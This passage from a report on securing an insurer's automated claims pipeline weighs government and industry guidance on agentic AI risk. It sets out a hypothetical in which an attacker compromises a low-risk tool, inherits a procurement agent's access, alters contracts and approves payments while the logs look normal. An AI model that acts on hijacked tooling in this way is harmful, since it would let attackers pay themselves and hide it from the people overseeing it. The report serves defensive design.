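The decision needs to be reviewed whenever the model changes, even if the new model is better, and whenever an agent gets a new tool. For example, if the research agent could also message repair shops, a fraudster posing as a shop could answer its questions.

The threshold of three false invoices is based on the same figures as the decision. If there are ten attempts a month and each has a 5% chance of success, three or more will succeed in only about 1% of months. Three confirmed cases are therefore a strong sign that the success rate or the number of attempts has risen, especially since the insurer won't discover every fraud.

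The last line matters because the insurer needs a default action for when the acceptance expires. The Five Eyes guidance recommends reducing an agent's autonomy and access when failures occur, and the insurer should decide in advance how it will do this. Sending all 2,000 claims to the handlers would overload them again and make their reviews unreliable. Holding the 200 claims from new shops is a smaller step that the department can carry out.

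### How much risk anyone should accept

The Five Eyes guidance might rule out the claims pipeline altogether. It says organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Claim files contain addresses, bank details and accounts of injuries, so processing them is a sensitive task whatever controls the pipeline has.

Other parts of the guidance are less strict. It recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, in addition to agreement among several agents, which would be unnecessary if agents were never involved in such actions. It also describes expanding an agent's access and autonomy in phases. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reads it as recommending cautious, incremental adoption, starting with clearly defined low-risk tasks. That fits the whole document better than reading it as a permanent ban, but the sentence about low-risk tasks is plain enough that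 a government department would be wise to follow it literally.

OWASP allows more, since it assumes that agents will have tools for financial, medical or administrative functions and asks for explicit user approval when they use them. Elsewhere it recommends automating low-risk approvals so that reviewers don't tire. Meta's Rule of Two also permits an agent to combine untrusted input, private data and the power to act if someone supervises it. These positions rely heavily on the person who approves, and the experiments suggest that this person often misses what matters.

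An advantage of the Five Eyes limit is that it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. But the guidance's example shows why labelling tasks as low-risk isn't enough. In it, an organisation lets an agent handle procurement approvals and messages to suppliers, with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. The organisation reviews these permissions only once, at the start, and other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits all of the agent's access. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

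The example is hypothetical, but the original claims pipeline had nearly the same design. An attacker who controlled its text extraction package could have used the shared login to pay anyone. With the controls in the register, the same attacker could alter invoices, but the payment service would still select the account and limit payment to €1,000 unless a handler approved more. The tool is equally low-risk in both versions, but the permissions around it differ, so an organisation should judge a task by the worst outcome those permissions allow.

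By that standard, paying small claims automatically is a reasonable risk, even though it departs from the guidance's limit on sensitive tasks. The insurer should add the departure and its reasons to the acceptance statement, so that the head of claims signs for it too. Letting the payment agent email claimants is reasonable only while it can access just one claim at a time. David C writes that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. If the insurer's database is too old to restrict the agent to one claim, the agent shouldn't send email.
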